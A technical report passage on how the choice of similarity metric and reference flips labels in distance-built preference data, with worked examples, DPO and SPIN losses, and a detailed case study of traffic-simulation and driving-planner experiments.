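# How the choice of similarity metric shapes automatically built preference data

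## How preference labels are made from distance to a reference

Preference data record which of two outputs is better for the same input. Developers use them to adjust language models, image generators, robots and traffic simulators after a first round of training, because they consider it easier to compare two outputs than to write down everything that makes an output good. Each record, called a preference pair, contains an input, an output labelled better and an output labelled worse. People originally supplied the labels, and often still do.

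Some outputs take people a long time to judge. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, asked five people to rank 500 pairs of simulated traffic scenes by realism. A ranking took 0.7 seconds on average when the scene had one road user and 42.1 seconds when it had 80. From these times, they estimated that labelling the data for their own experiment would have taken one person about 633 days. Instead, they used the training data, where every scene came with a recording of what the real road users had done. A program measured how far each simulated scene was from the recording and labelled the closer of two scenes as better.

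The recording here is a reference, an example of good behaviour that outputs are compared with. A reference can also be a human translation, a photograph, an accepted code fix or a model answer. This report uses "similarity metric" for any rule that scores how close an output is to a reference, although many such rules are not metrics in the strict mathematical sense. Pairs of outputs labelled with such a metric are called distance-built preferences. They are easy to produce, but the metric determines which output counts as better, and two reasonable metrics can give opposite labels to the same pair. This reversal is called a label flip.

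### The procedure

The recipe has five steps.

1. Take an input for which a reference exists.
2. Sample several outputs for that input from the policy, meaning the system in training, seen as a rule that produces outputs or actions.
3. Measure the distance from each output to the reference.
4. Form pairs of outputs and label the closer one better.
5. Train the policy on the pairs.

Tian and Goel sampled 64 rollouts (complete runs of behaviour) for each traffic scene and ranked them by distance to the recorded drive. They treated the 16 closest as preferred and the 16 farthest as unpreferred, which gave 16 comparisons per scene, and discarded the 32 in the middle. Discarding the middle is a sensible precaution because a small change in the metric can easily reorder two rollouts at nearly the same distance, but it doesn't correct the label of a rollout that the metric places at the wrong end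 of the ranking.

Written out, the labelling rule concerns a triplet: a reference $\xi_e$ and two candidates $\xi_i$ and $\xi_j$. If $d$ is the distance, then

$$d(\xi_i, \xi_e) < d(\xi_j, \xi_e) \;\Rightarrow\; \xi_i \succ \xi_j,$$

where the sign $\succ$ means "is better than". After this step the distances themselves are gone. A candidate that wins by a hair and a candidate that wins by a mile leave the same record in the dataset.

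### From labels to training

To learn from such records, a training method needs an assumption about how labels relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into chances of winning a comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build their method on it. For two outputs $a$ and $b$ of the same input, the formula is

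$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

Here $r$ is a hidden score for how good an output is, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$. This probability depends only on $a$'s score minus $b$'s. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%.

Before 2023 the common practice was to fit a separate reward model to the labels and then to run reinforcement learning, which raised the modelled reward while penalising drift from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues removed the middle stage. The policy that solves the penalised problem has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, that relation expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends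 only on the input. The extra term cancels when one subtracts one output's reward from the other's. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \beta\,h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
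- $y_w$ is the winning output of a pair and $y_l$ the losing one.
- $h(y)$ is the log ratio of an output: positive if training has made the output more probable, negative if less.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to output $y$ for input $x$.
- $\pi_0$ is the frozen starting model. The literature calls it the "reference model", but it has nothing to do with the reference to which a metric compares outputs.
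- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss holds the policy near the starting model.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

At the start of training the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently orders against the label. This concentrates training on the policy's mistakes when humans supply the labels, but with distance-built labels, a pair mislabelled by a poor metric gets the same heavy weight as a real mistake by the policy.

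Bradley–Terry also fits this use poorly because it describes judges who sometimes disagree, whereas a fixed metric with a fixed reference gives a pair the same label every time. Under the formula, a 100% chance of winning requires an infinite gap in scores. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead relates distance to the probability of winning by using the negative distance to the reference as the score. A candidate at distance 1 then beats one at distance 2 with a probability of 73%, but beats one at distance 1.1 with a probability of only about 52%. However, the researchers used the formula in the opposite direction, to learn the measure of distance from preferences. A simulated person ranked triplets of robot videos, and the researchers adjusted the measure until it agreed with the rankings.

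Tian and Goel trained on their traffic pairs with a method related to DPO that sums the same log ratios over the time steps of a rollout. As in DPO, the loss takes into account which rollout was preferred, but not the recorded drive or the distance to it.

### Pairs in which the reference always wins

An older scheme needs no distance at all. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, pair each reference with an output of the model itself and label the reference better every time. Their name for the method is self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN. Its loss is

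$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y$ is the reference answer, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the model from the previous round, $y'$ is an answer which that older model generated, $p_\theta$ is the model now in training, and $\lambda$ has the role of $\beta$. The function $\ell$ can be any decreasing convex function with a negative slope at zero. If it is $\log(1+e^{-t})$, which Chen and colleagues chose, the expression has the same form as the DPO loss, with the reference in the winner's seat. After each round the newly trained model generates the next set of losers.

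Chen and colleagues prove that the process comes to rest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers, since there is then nothing left to tell the two apart. They acknowledge that this puts a ceiling on the method. Below the ceiling it worked well. Starting from a language model with seven billion parameters and 50,000 prompts, they raised its average on a leaderboard of six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round brought 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and the gains then shrank towards zero. The first round alone roughly matched DPO training on about 62,000 pairs that the language model GPT-4 had judged. (Chen and colleagues describe the winning answers as human. In this experiment they came from a corpus of dialogues that OpenAI's models had generated.)

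When a pair consists of the reference and another output, the choice of metric cannot flip the label, because the reference is at distance zero from itself under any ordinary distance. The label depends only on where each output came from. Labeling by source is common elsewhere too. *DCRM* (2025), a study of what makes a good response pair, describes datasets in which the stronger of two models always provides the preferred answer. Pairs built from the reference don't rank the model's own outputs against each other, so the model may learn little about which of its many possible answers is least bad.

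Tian and Goel tested how much that matters in traffic by training one model on 16 pairs per scene labeled by distance and another on 16 pairs in which the recorded drive always won. The first reached a realism score of 0.739 and the second 0.720. The model had scored 0.721 before either round of training, so the second set of pairs did not improve realism. The first model gave the higher probability to the rollout preferred by the distance 84% of the time, and the second did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Only the first model had trained on that ranking, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the realism score, although the realism score draws on the same driving features as the distance.

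They offer two explanations. The first is that the model had already learned to give the recorded drives a high probability in its first round of training. Further training raised that probability again but barely changed the order of the model's own rollouts. The second is that smoothness provides a shortcut, because it separates recorded drives from generated ones very well but is a poor guide to which generated drive is better. In a separate experiment, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart, and it was right 83% of the time, largely by relying on smoothness. Real cars move smoothly, while the generated paths often had a slight zigzag. When the classifier was applied to generated scenes, it gave a human-like but zigzagging scene a 19% chance of being preferred and a smooth scene with unhuman-like behaviour an 88% chance.

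Chen and colleagues measured clear gains from SPIN for language, and the traffic results don't refute them. The traffic model had only one million parameters, and its outputs were easy to tell apart from the recordings. But the comparison does explain the appeal of ranking outputs against each other, which requires a metric.

### Distances used directly as rewards

A developer can also skip the pairs and use closeness itself as the reward in reinforcement learning. For text this requires a way to turn sentences into something measurable. An encoder is a model that maps a text, an image or a state of the world to an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it. The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

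$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by both vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) converts the cosine $s$ between a generated text and its reference into a reward, using a threshold $\tau$. The reward is 0 if $s$ is at or below $\tau$, and $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ above it. With a threshold of 0.6, a text with a cosine of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.5, while texts at 0.3 and 0.6 both get 0. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a stronger "parent" model writes the reference, and an adjustable parameter adds emphasis to outputs that come very close to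 it. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) matches each word or word fragment of an answer to the most similar one in the reference answer and builds the reward from the averaged cosines.

A reward computed from a distance keeps the size of each gap, so the threshold and the extra emphasis change what the policy learns. A label keeps only the order of the distances, so with a single reference, squaring the distance or stretching its upper end changes the rewards but not the labels. Labels are therefore unaffected by some arbitrary choices, and they often take less computation. Tian and Goel considered turning their distance into a reward for each time step but decided against it because they would have had to solve a computationally demanding matching problem at every step of reinforcement learning.

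### Four places where a choice enters

Whoever builds preferences from distances makes four choices, whether or not they notice making them:

- the reference: which example stands for good behaviour, and who or what produced it;
- the encoder: which properties of an output become numbers;
- the distance: how differences in those numbers combine into one score;
- the aggregation: how several references for the same input yield one label.

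The reference matters most when an input has many good answers. A recorded drive shows only what one driver did at a junction, though a cautious driver and a brisk one may both have been right. Model-written references add another problem because they can contain errors. Under the parent-guided scheme, an output that corrects the parent's error is farther from the reference than one that repeats it, all else being equal, so it scores lower.

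An encoder discards information that no later step can recover, so two texts with the same embedding are at the same distance from every reference. The encoder also affects what the distance means. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for a family of linear recommendation models, which learn one vector for each user and one for each item. Under one common form of training, stretching any coordinate of the item vectors and shrinking the same coordinate of the user vectors by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between items. One such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero, while another gives the same model a quite different pattern of similarities. A second form of training does not allow this rescaling, though the paper leaves open whether the resulting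 cosines are the best ones. The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, which is plausible, but their paper does not prove it.

A broader test suggests that the choice of metric matters mainly for certain encoders. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity formulas on 19 text encoders and seven datasets, checking how well each formula reproduced the datasets' own similarity labels. On the ten encoders that spread their embeddings fairly evenly across directions, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation. On the other nine, which concentrated much of the variation in a few directions, the best alternative gained 0.055. A formula that compares only the rank order of the coordinates achieved nearly all of that gain. When Parupudi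 removed the dominant directions, cosine improved and the other formulas lost almost all of their advantage.

So the choice of encoder affects how much the distance formula matters, and a developer using an encoder whose embeddings are well spread can worry less about the formula. I would be cautious about applying this to preference pairs, though, because a correlation over thousands of sentence pairs can stay the same even when the preferred response changes in individual close cases.

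### What a distance decides

Any distance metric ignores some differences between an output and the reference and weights the others relative to each other. Suppose an encoder describes each output by two numbers, its error in tone and its error in fact, both measured against the reference. Output A is off by 3 in tone and 1 in fact, and output B is off by 1 in tone and 2 in fact. With equal weights, the sum of squared errors is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$ for A and $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ for B, so B is closer to the reference and is labeled as preferred. If the squared factual error has a weight of 5 instead, the sums are $9 + 5 = 14$ for A and $1 + 20 = 21$ for B, so A is preferred.

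For a general weight $w$ on fact, the two scores are equal when $9 + w = 1 + 4w$, which gives $w = 8/3$. Below that weight the dataset trains the policy to prefer B, and above it to prefer A. The form of the error also matters. With absolute errors instead of squared ones, the scores are $3 + w$ and $1 + 2w$, and the preference flips at $w = 2$. At a weight of 2.3, squared errors therefore favour B and absolute errors favour A. If A is also twice as long as B and the encoder does not measure length, length has a weight of zero.

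Weighting all features equally is also a choice, and an odd one when they are measured in unrelated units. Some developers set the weights openly. Tian and Goel weight collisions, speed and other driving features by hand, and *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) computes separate rewards for the content and the style of an answer, each by fixed rules derived from a reference. Whether a factual slip should count 8/3 times as much as a lapse in tone is at least partly a value judgment. A ready-made embedding also weights such differences against each other, but those weights are not written down anywhere.

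Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it can produce a different preference label than straight-line distance. With a reference embedding at (10, 0), a candidate at (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 because it points in the same direction, while a candidate at (9, 3) has a similarity of about 0.95. But the second candidate is closer by straight-line distance, at about 3.2 against 9, so the label flips. If all vectors are first scaled to length one, the two metrics always rank candidates in the same order, but whatever the lengths had encoded is lost.

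Behaviour that unfolds over time needs one more decision, namely which moment of a rollout to compare with which moment of the reference. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics concerned with moving things at the lowest total cost, offers one answer. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) introduces the idea as a preference for "the least possible effort". *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (2023) states it for a rollout $o_1, \dots, o_T$ and an expert demonstration $o^e_1, \dots, o^e_T$:

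$$W = \min_{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} c(o_i, o^e_j)\,\mu(i,j), \qquad \sum_i \mu(i,j) = \sum_j \mu(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}.$$

The cost $c$ measures how different two observations are, and $\mu(i,j)$ is the share of moment $i$ in the rollout that is matched to moment $j$ in the demonstration. The shares cannot be negative, and the constraints give every moment the same total share, so a rollout cannot get a low cost by matching one good moment to everything. The minimum $W$ is the distance. The negative of each moment's part of the cost can serve as its reward.

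Suppose a demonstration runs through scenes a, b, c, d, and a slow robot produces a, a, b, c. The distance between two scenes is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ. Comparing the sequences step by step gives three mismatches out of four, for an average distance of 0.75. Optimal transport instead pairs a with a, b with b and c with c, leaving only the extra a to pair with d, for a distance of 0.25. *See to Touch* (2023), which uses this method to train a robot hand, notes that a rollout delayed by one step is penalized only lightly. That tolerance suits tasks where timing hardly matters, but optimal transport also gives the reversed sequence d, c, b, a a distance of 0, because the formula doesn't account for order unless the observations themselves encode it.

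### When references disagree

Suppose five experts answer the same question with 0, 0, 3, 4 and 13, and a developer wants the output closest to all of them. Which output is closest depends on how the developer measures each error before averaging.

| Output | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8 | 4.0 | 2 of 5 |
| 3 | 23.8 | 3.4 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 | 22.8 | 3.6 | 1 of 5 |

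Averaged squared error favours 4, the mean of the five numbers. Averaged absolute error favours 3, the median, and exact match favours 0, the most frequent answer. Under its own metric, each of these beats every other possible output, not just the others in the table. Squaring gives the expert at 13 a strong influence on the result, while under absolute error that expert has no more influence than someone at 5 would. Exact match treats all wrong answers the same, however far off they are. The mean often matches none of the references, which is how squared error produces blurred images.

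Statisticians have long known that the choice of error measure can change which forecast ranks best. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The first knew the process behind the data and forecast its true mean each day, the second always forecast 5, and the third always forecast 0.05. The first ranked best on squared error, but the third ranked best on absolute error, with 0.96 against the first's 0.97, and the second ranked best on error measured relative to the forecast. Forecasting the median minimises absolute error, and the values were so skewed that the median was less than half the mean, so a forecaster who reports means will do poorly on that measure. Gneiting concludes that asking for a "best" forecast is not meaningful without naming the measure or the target, and the same applies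 to asking which output is "closest" to a reference.

*Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* compares each rollout with the nearest expert demonstration instead of averaging across references. Applied to the five numbers, this rule gives 0, 3, 4 and 13 a distance of zero, and an isolated expert counts as much as two who agree.

Many datasets hold only one reference per input, so the references are aggregated only implicitly, across many labels. Suppose each label uses one of the five references 0, 0, 3, 4 and 13, drawn at random. Squared and absolute error then give the same labels, because the smaller of two distances also has the smaller square. Under both metrics, most labels favour the median, 3, over any other output. When 3 is compared with the mean, 4, the references 0, 0 and 3 favour 3, so it is preferred in 60% of labels. When 3 is compared with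 0, the references 3, 4 and 13 favour 3, again 60%. This holds in general because, for any other output, at least half of the references lie at the median or on the opposite side of it from that output, and all of these are closer to the median. A developer who picked squared error to target the mean would therefore get labels that mostly favour the median.

Squared and absolute error always give the same preference labels when each output is a single number compared with one reference. When each output has two numbers, they can give different labels, even with one reference. For example, an output with errors of 3 and 0 has a total squared error of 9 and a total absolute error of 3, while an output with errors of 2 and 2 has totals of 8 and 4. The second output is better by squared error, but the first is better by absolute error.

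## Simulated traffic: position error against weighted driving features

Companies that develop self-driving cars test the software in simulation, where the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians need to behave like real ones. When developers replay recorded traffic, the recorded drivers don't react to the self-driving car, so they seem far more aggressive than they were. Developers therefore train models to generate the traffic, and the self-driving company Waymo has run a public contest for such models since 2023. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the task. Given about one second of observed traffic, a model generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users in each.

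Tian and Goel, of UC Berkeley and Waymo, used two distance metrics to build preference data for their one-million-parameter traffic model. With each metric, they built preference pairs from the 16 closest and 16 farthest rollouts per scene. Training on pairs labeled by position error, a standard measure in driving research, made the simulated traffic slightly less realistic than before, while training on pairs labeled by a weighted list of driving features made it more realistic.

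### Two distances to the same drive

Average displacement error, or ADE, is the mean gap between where a road user is in the rollout and where it was at the same moment in the recording:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - p^e_t\rVert .$$

Here $p_t$ is the simulated position at step $t$, $p^e_t$ the recorded one and $T$ the number of steps. ADE needs no map and no hand-set weights, but Montali and colleagues note that it counts realistic drives as errors when they differ from the recorded one. Researchers often also report the minimum ADE, which uses only the model's best sample for each scene.

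The other distance leaves position out altogether. It describes each road user at each moment by five numbers: collision status, distance to the road boundary, clearance to other road users, control effort and speed. The weights are 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1. Tian and Goel don't state the units of the features or exactly where the weights enter the formula, but on one natural reading the cost of matching a simulated moment to a recorded one is

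$$\bar c = \sqrt{10\,\Delta_{\text{collision}}^2 + 5\,\Delta_{\text{boundary}}^2 + 2\,\Delta_{\text{clearance}}^2 + \Delta_{\text{effort}}^2 + \Delta_{\text{speed}}^2}\,,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two moments in that feature. Optimal transport then finds the cheapest matching of moments, separately for each road user, and the distance adds up the results:

$$d(\xi_s,\xi_e) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T}\bar c\big(\phi(o^i_{t,s}),\,\phi(o^i_{t',e})\big)\,\mu^{i,*}_{t,t'} .$$

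$N$ is the number of road users, $\phi(o^i_{t,s})$ is the list of five numbers for road user $i$ at step $t$ of the sampled rollout, and $\phi(o^i_{t',e})$ is the corresponding list at step $t'$ of the recording. $\mu^{i,*}_{t,t'}$ is the share of the optimal matching that links those two steps, and each road user's shares add up to one.

The two distances can give opposite labels, as in this made-up case. A recorded car drives straight ahead for eight seconds at 10 metres per second. In rollout A, the car waits one second before setting off and then drives exactly as recorded. In rollout B, it keeps pace with the recording but 1.5 metres to one side, and scrapes a parked van for one second. The ADE is 9.4 metres for A and 1.5 metres for B, so position error ranks B higher even though it hits the van. With metres and seconds as units, the weighted distance is 1.25 for A and about 3.5 for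 B, even before adding the clearance term, so it ranks A higher.

### What the weights trade off

The weights determine how large an error in one feature must be to count as much as an error in another. In the units above, a moment in collision counts as much as a speed error of 3.2 metres per second (about 11 kilometres per hour), or a 1.4-metre error in distance to the road boundary, which a car can make without touching anything. If the weights multiply the differences before squaring instead of after, the equivalent speed error rises to 36 kilometres per hour. These equivalences are not obvious from the weights 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1, and rescaling a single feature would change them.

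Because the formula measures differences from the recording, it penalises a car equally for being more or less cautious than the recorded driver. Keeping two metres more clearance gets the same penalty as keeping two metres less. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises squared position error for the same reason. In emergency braking, a path that runs ahead of the human's may end in a rear-end collision, while one that lags behind it tends to be safe. Errors in the recordings also distort the comparison. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) reports that incomplete maps make some recorded vehicles appear to hit the map boundary when they enter a parking area. A simulated car that stays on the mapped road would then be farther from the reference than one that repeats the apparent mistake.

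Crowded scenes cause another problem because the distance is a sum over road users. One second of contact between a car and a pedestrian puts two road users in collision for an eighth of the rollout, which adds about 0.8 to the distance if nothing else differs. Eighty other road users whose speeds are each off by 0.01 metres per second add the same amount, so a rollout with a collision can still be among the 16 closest.

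### What each distance taught the model

Tian and Goel first compared the two distances without any training. They sampled 128 simulations per scene, ranked them by each distance in turn, and measured the realism of ranks 1 to 32, then 2 to 33, and so on down the list. Realism rose as ADE fell, until further reductions had little effect on it. The weighted distance correlated with realism more closely and over a wider range.

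The contrast was sharper in training. The realism score combines measures of motion (speeds and accelerations), interaction (collisions and gaps between road users) and map compliance (staying on the road). Higher is better in every column except the last.

| Preference labels | Realism | Motion | Interaction | Map | Minimum ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.721 | 0.417 | 0.778 | 0.815 | 1.398 |
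| Position error | 0.714 | 0.393 | 0.780 | 0.812 | 1.379 |
| All five features | 0.739 | 0.415 | 0.786 | 0.867 | 1.413 |
| Collision feature alone | 0.724 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 1.527 |
| Progress feature alone | 0.710 | 0.421 | 0.760 | 0.812 | 1.483 |
| Comfort feature alone | 0.705 | 0.411 | 0.744 | 0.820 | 1.581 |

Position labels improved position accuracy, reducing the minimum ADE from 1.398 to 1.379, the best value in the table, but performance declined elsewhere, mostly in the motion component. The five features raised realism by 0.018, a little under half the distance to SMART, which scored 0.761 with about a hundred times as many parameters. Nearly all of that gain came from the map component, while interaction improved by only 0.008.

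The single-feature results follow a similar pattern. Collision labels gave the best interaction score and progress labels the best motion score. Comfort labels slightly improved the map component but no other. Progress and comfort labels both made the model less realistic overall, which Tian and Goel attribute to more collisions. They suggest that collision labels helped because the starting model already drove reasonably well but did not take collisions into account. However, the gain from 0.721 to 0.724 is small, and the paper reports one figure per setting without repeated training runs.

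In their ablation, Tian and Goel did not test distance to the road boundary by itself, although the largest improvement was in staying on the road. They also report no run with other weights, so the results support using all five features together but give little evidence about whether weights of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1 are better than equal weights.

The losing rollouts also mattered. When Tian and Goel trained the model only to imitate the 32 closest rollouts, realism reached 0.723 with the weighted distance and 0.715 with ADE. Imitating the good rollouts also made the bad ones more probable, perhaps because both came from the same model and were similar. With only half a comparison per scene, even the weighted distance made the model worse than it was before training, and only larger datasets improved it. Tian and Goel attribute the early loss to over-optimisation of an incomplete signal. They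 did not repeat this test with position labels, but adding more labels from the same metric would still favour matching positions.

### How independent is the realism score?

The contest's score measures how probable the recorded traffic is under the model. For each of several measurements, the organisers build a histogram from the 32 rollouts, look up the probability of the recorded value, and average the results with fixed weights. Tian and Goel stress that this differs from their distance, which compares one rollout at a time with the recording. Such a distance cannot measure variety among rollouts, which can raise the contest's score. Montali and colleagues found that 32 varied rollouts from one model scored 11% better than 32 copies of its most likely rollout.

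But the score and the distance use nearly the same features. Collisions, distance to the road edge, gaps to other road users and speed appear in both, and control effort is closely related to the accelerations in the score. Both also give extra weight to safety, so the realism score already includes a judgment about which departures from reality matter most. The 2023 rules counted collisions and road departures double, expressly to promote safety. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) reports that by 2025 each had a weight of 0.25, so together they made up half the score.

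The gap between 0.739 and 0.714 is therefore partly due to one distance resembling the test while the other doesn't. The order reverses on minimum ADE. The study shows convincingly that the choice of distance changes what the model learns, but its evidence that the weighted features produce better traffic is weaker. Resemblance to the test doesn't explain all the results, since comfort labels lowered even the motion component they resemble.

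Training a model to stay close to recorded positions can still help. Pei and colleagues report that a further round of training, which keeps SMART's own rollouts near the recorded path, raised realism from 0.7814 to 0.7846 and lowered minimum ADE from 1.393 to 1.307. That method corrects the model at every step and labels no rollout as a loser. Ranking complete eight-second rollouts by ADE is cruder, because a short delay at the start causes a large position error at every later step, as with rollout A above.

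### The case for hand-made features

Tian and Goel set the features by hand instead of learning them with an encoder because the driving industry has long used and checked these features, which makes for a controlled experiment, and because developers often want to adjust a model on a named criterion such as progress. A learned encoder might capture more, but it needs its own training and may pick up accidental patterns, as their classifier did when it rated smooth motion highly even for a car stuck on the road. Always treating the recorded drive as the preferred one in training gave a worse minimum ADE than using the weighted distance (1.539 against 1.413).

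This is a good argument for readable features but a weaker one for these particular weights. Tian and Goel themselves write that people do not always prefer a rollout with a smaller distance.

The paper's other argument is that human labelling would take 633 days. That figure would be consistent with one person working around the clock and spending about seven seconds on each of some 7.8 million comparisons (16 in each of the dataset's 486,995 training scenes). At eight hours a day, the same work would take more than seven working years. However, checking a metric takes far fewer labels than replacing it. Five people had already ranked 500 pairs of simulations by realism for the time estimate. The paper reports how long they took, but not how often their rankings agreed with the distance. That comparison would have been the closest thing in the study to a measure of quality that does not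 depend on the metric under test.

### Position error and human ratings

Later work on planning, where a model proposes a path for the self-driving car itself, does include human ratings. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,021 rare and difficult driving scenes. For a critical moment in a scene, trained raters scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a safety violation, a legal violation or a slow reaction, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters could deduct more when faults occurred together.

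A model's path then receives the score of a rated path that it follows closely enough. At normal speeds, this means being within 7.2 metres ahead or behind and 1.8 metres to either side after five seconds. Outside that box, the score falls steeply to a minimum of 4. The Rater Feedback Score therefore also measures distance to references, but it uses three references of known quality. It also tolerates a car that arrives early or late much more than one that strays sideways, whereas ADE treats errors of the same size equally in every direction.

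Across 19 submissions, Xu, Lin and colleagues found only a mild tendency for models with lower ADE to earn higher ratings. WayNet's ADE of 2.8 metres was among the best, but its rating was well below most others. *HERMES* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Dream-VLA was farther from the recorded drive than LightEMMA after five seconds (4.15 metres on average against 3.74) but scored higher (7.17 against 6.52).

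Two entrants used these measures as training rewards. AutoVLA, trained with ADE, reached a rater score of 7.556, and Poutine, trained with the rater score, reached 7.986. Xu, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference in how much the training helped to the choice of reward. But the models also differed in their training data and in the reasoning text they learned from, and Poutine was evaluated on the same score it was trained on, so I would not conclude much from the size of the gap.

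In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by changing the source of the preferences while keeping the model. They showed 12 candidate paths per scene to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that reads both images and text, and paired its choice with each of the other 11. DPO on these pairs alone raised the rater score from 7.29 to 7.44 but worsened ADE from 3.11 to 3.79 metres, so a developer who looked only at ADE would have rejected the resulting model.

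With a better reference to imitate, the path that raters had scored highest, the model improved on both measures when preference pairs were added. Imitation alone gave a rating of 7.84 and an ADE of 3.08. Adding Gemini-labelled pairs gave 8.16 and 2.88, while adding pairs from human ratings gave 8.01 and 2.67. ADE in this experiment measured distance to the raters' favourite path, which is a more favourable test than distance to the path a driver actually took. The human pairs gave the smaller position error and Gemini's pairs the higher rating, so the choice between these two models depends on the measure.

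### Close to the human drive but unsafe

Shang and colleagues sample 1,024 paths and prefer the one that scores best on a mix of safety rules and similarity to the human drive. For the rejected path, they deliberately choose the one closest to the human drive among those with a poor safety score, even though a label based on position error could easily have preferred it.

Their safety score multiplies the marks for avoiding at-fault collisions and staying on the drivable area by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. An at-fault collision can therefore reduce the score to zero, however good the rest of the drive is, whereas in Tian and Goel's weighted sum, enough small improvements elsewhere can offset the collision.

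Before the preference stage, their model scored 82.5 out of 100 when it learned from human similarity alone, 87.2 from rules alone and 88.8 from both. The rules-only version drove aggressively and had a worse collision mark than the version trained only on human similarity, 95.3 against 97.6. Preference training that paired the best and worst paths then raised the combined model's score to 89.3, and using human-like but unsafe paths as the losers raised it to 90.0. The same rules guided the training and produced the final score, so these results have the same weakness as the traffic study. The rules-only version's lower collision mark is more informative, because it appeared even though that version was trained on a score that includes collisions.

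A plan with a small position error can also end in a crash. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from simulated drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human path (median 1.2 metres) than plans from completed drives (median 2.0 metres). The collisions may have happened in different kinds of scenes, so closeness need not have caused them. In a second comparison, which kept the scenes the same, changing the planned paths altered their distance from the human path by only centimetres but raised the driving score by 16.5 points for one model and 9.5 for another. Developers still use position error to choose the best path. *Improving While Deployed* (November 2026) defines the best of 133 candidate paths as the one with the lowest ADE over six seconds.

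Hand-written rules can also misjudge driving. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a widely used rule-based driving score with human choices in 1,166 pairs, each consisting of the recorded human drive and an alternative. The score agreed with the human choice in 41.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had picked pairs that such a score tends to get wrong, such as those where a driver briefly leaves the lane to pass a stopped vehicle, so the figure does not describe ordinary traffic. One researcher made all the choices, and nobody measured whether a second person would agree.

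In the same pairs, the annotator did not always prefer the reference, the recorded drive. Where the alternative differed mainly by making faster progress, the annotator preferred it in about 40% of cases. Over all 1,166 pairs, always choosing the recorded drive would have matched the annotator 78% of the time, slightly more often than the model that Song and colleagues trained as a judge, which matched 76% of the time. In the remaining 22% of pairs, any label based on distance to the recording would have been wrong by the annotator's standard, whatever the features or weights.

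## Robot manipulation: the image encoder and the order of steps

Engineers can compare two drives by clearance, speed and distance to the edge of the road. Nobody has a comparable list for tidying a kitchen counter, so comparing videos of a robot arm usually requires an image encoder, which determines which differences between the videos count. The order of steps also matters more in manipulation than in driving. A robot that closes a drawer before trying to put a bowl in it fails because it does the right steps in the wrong order.

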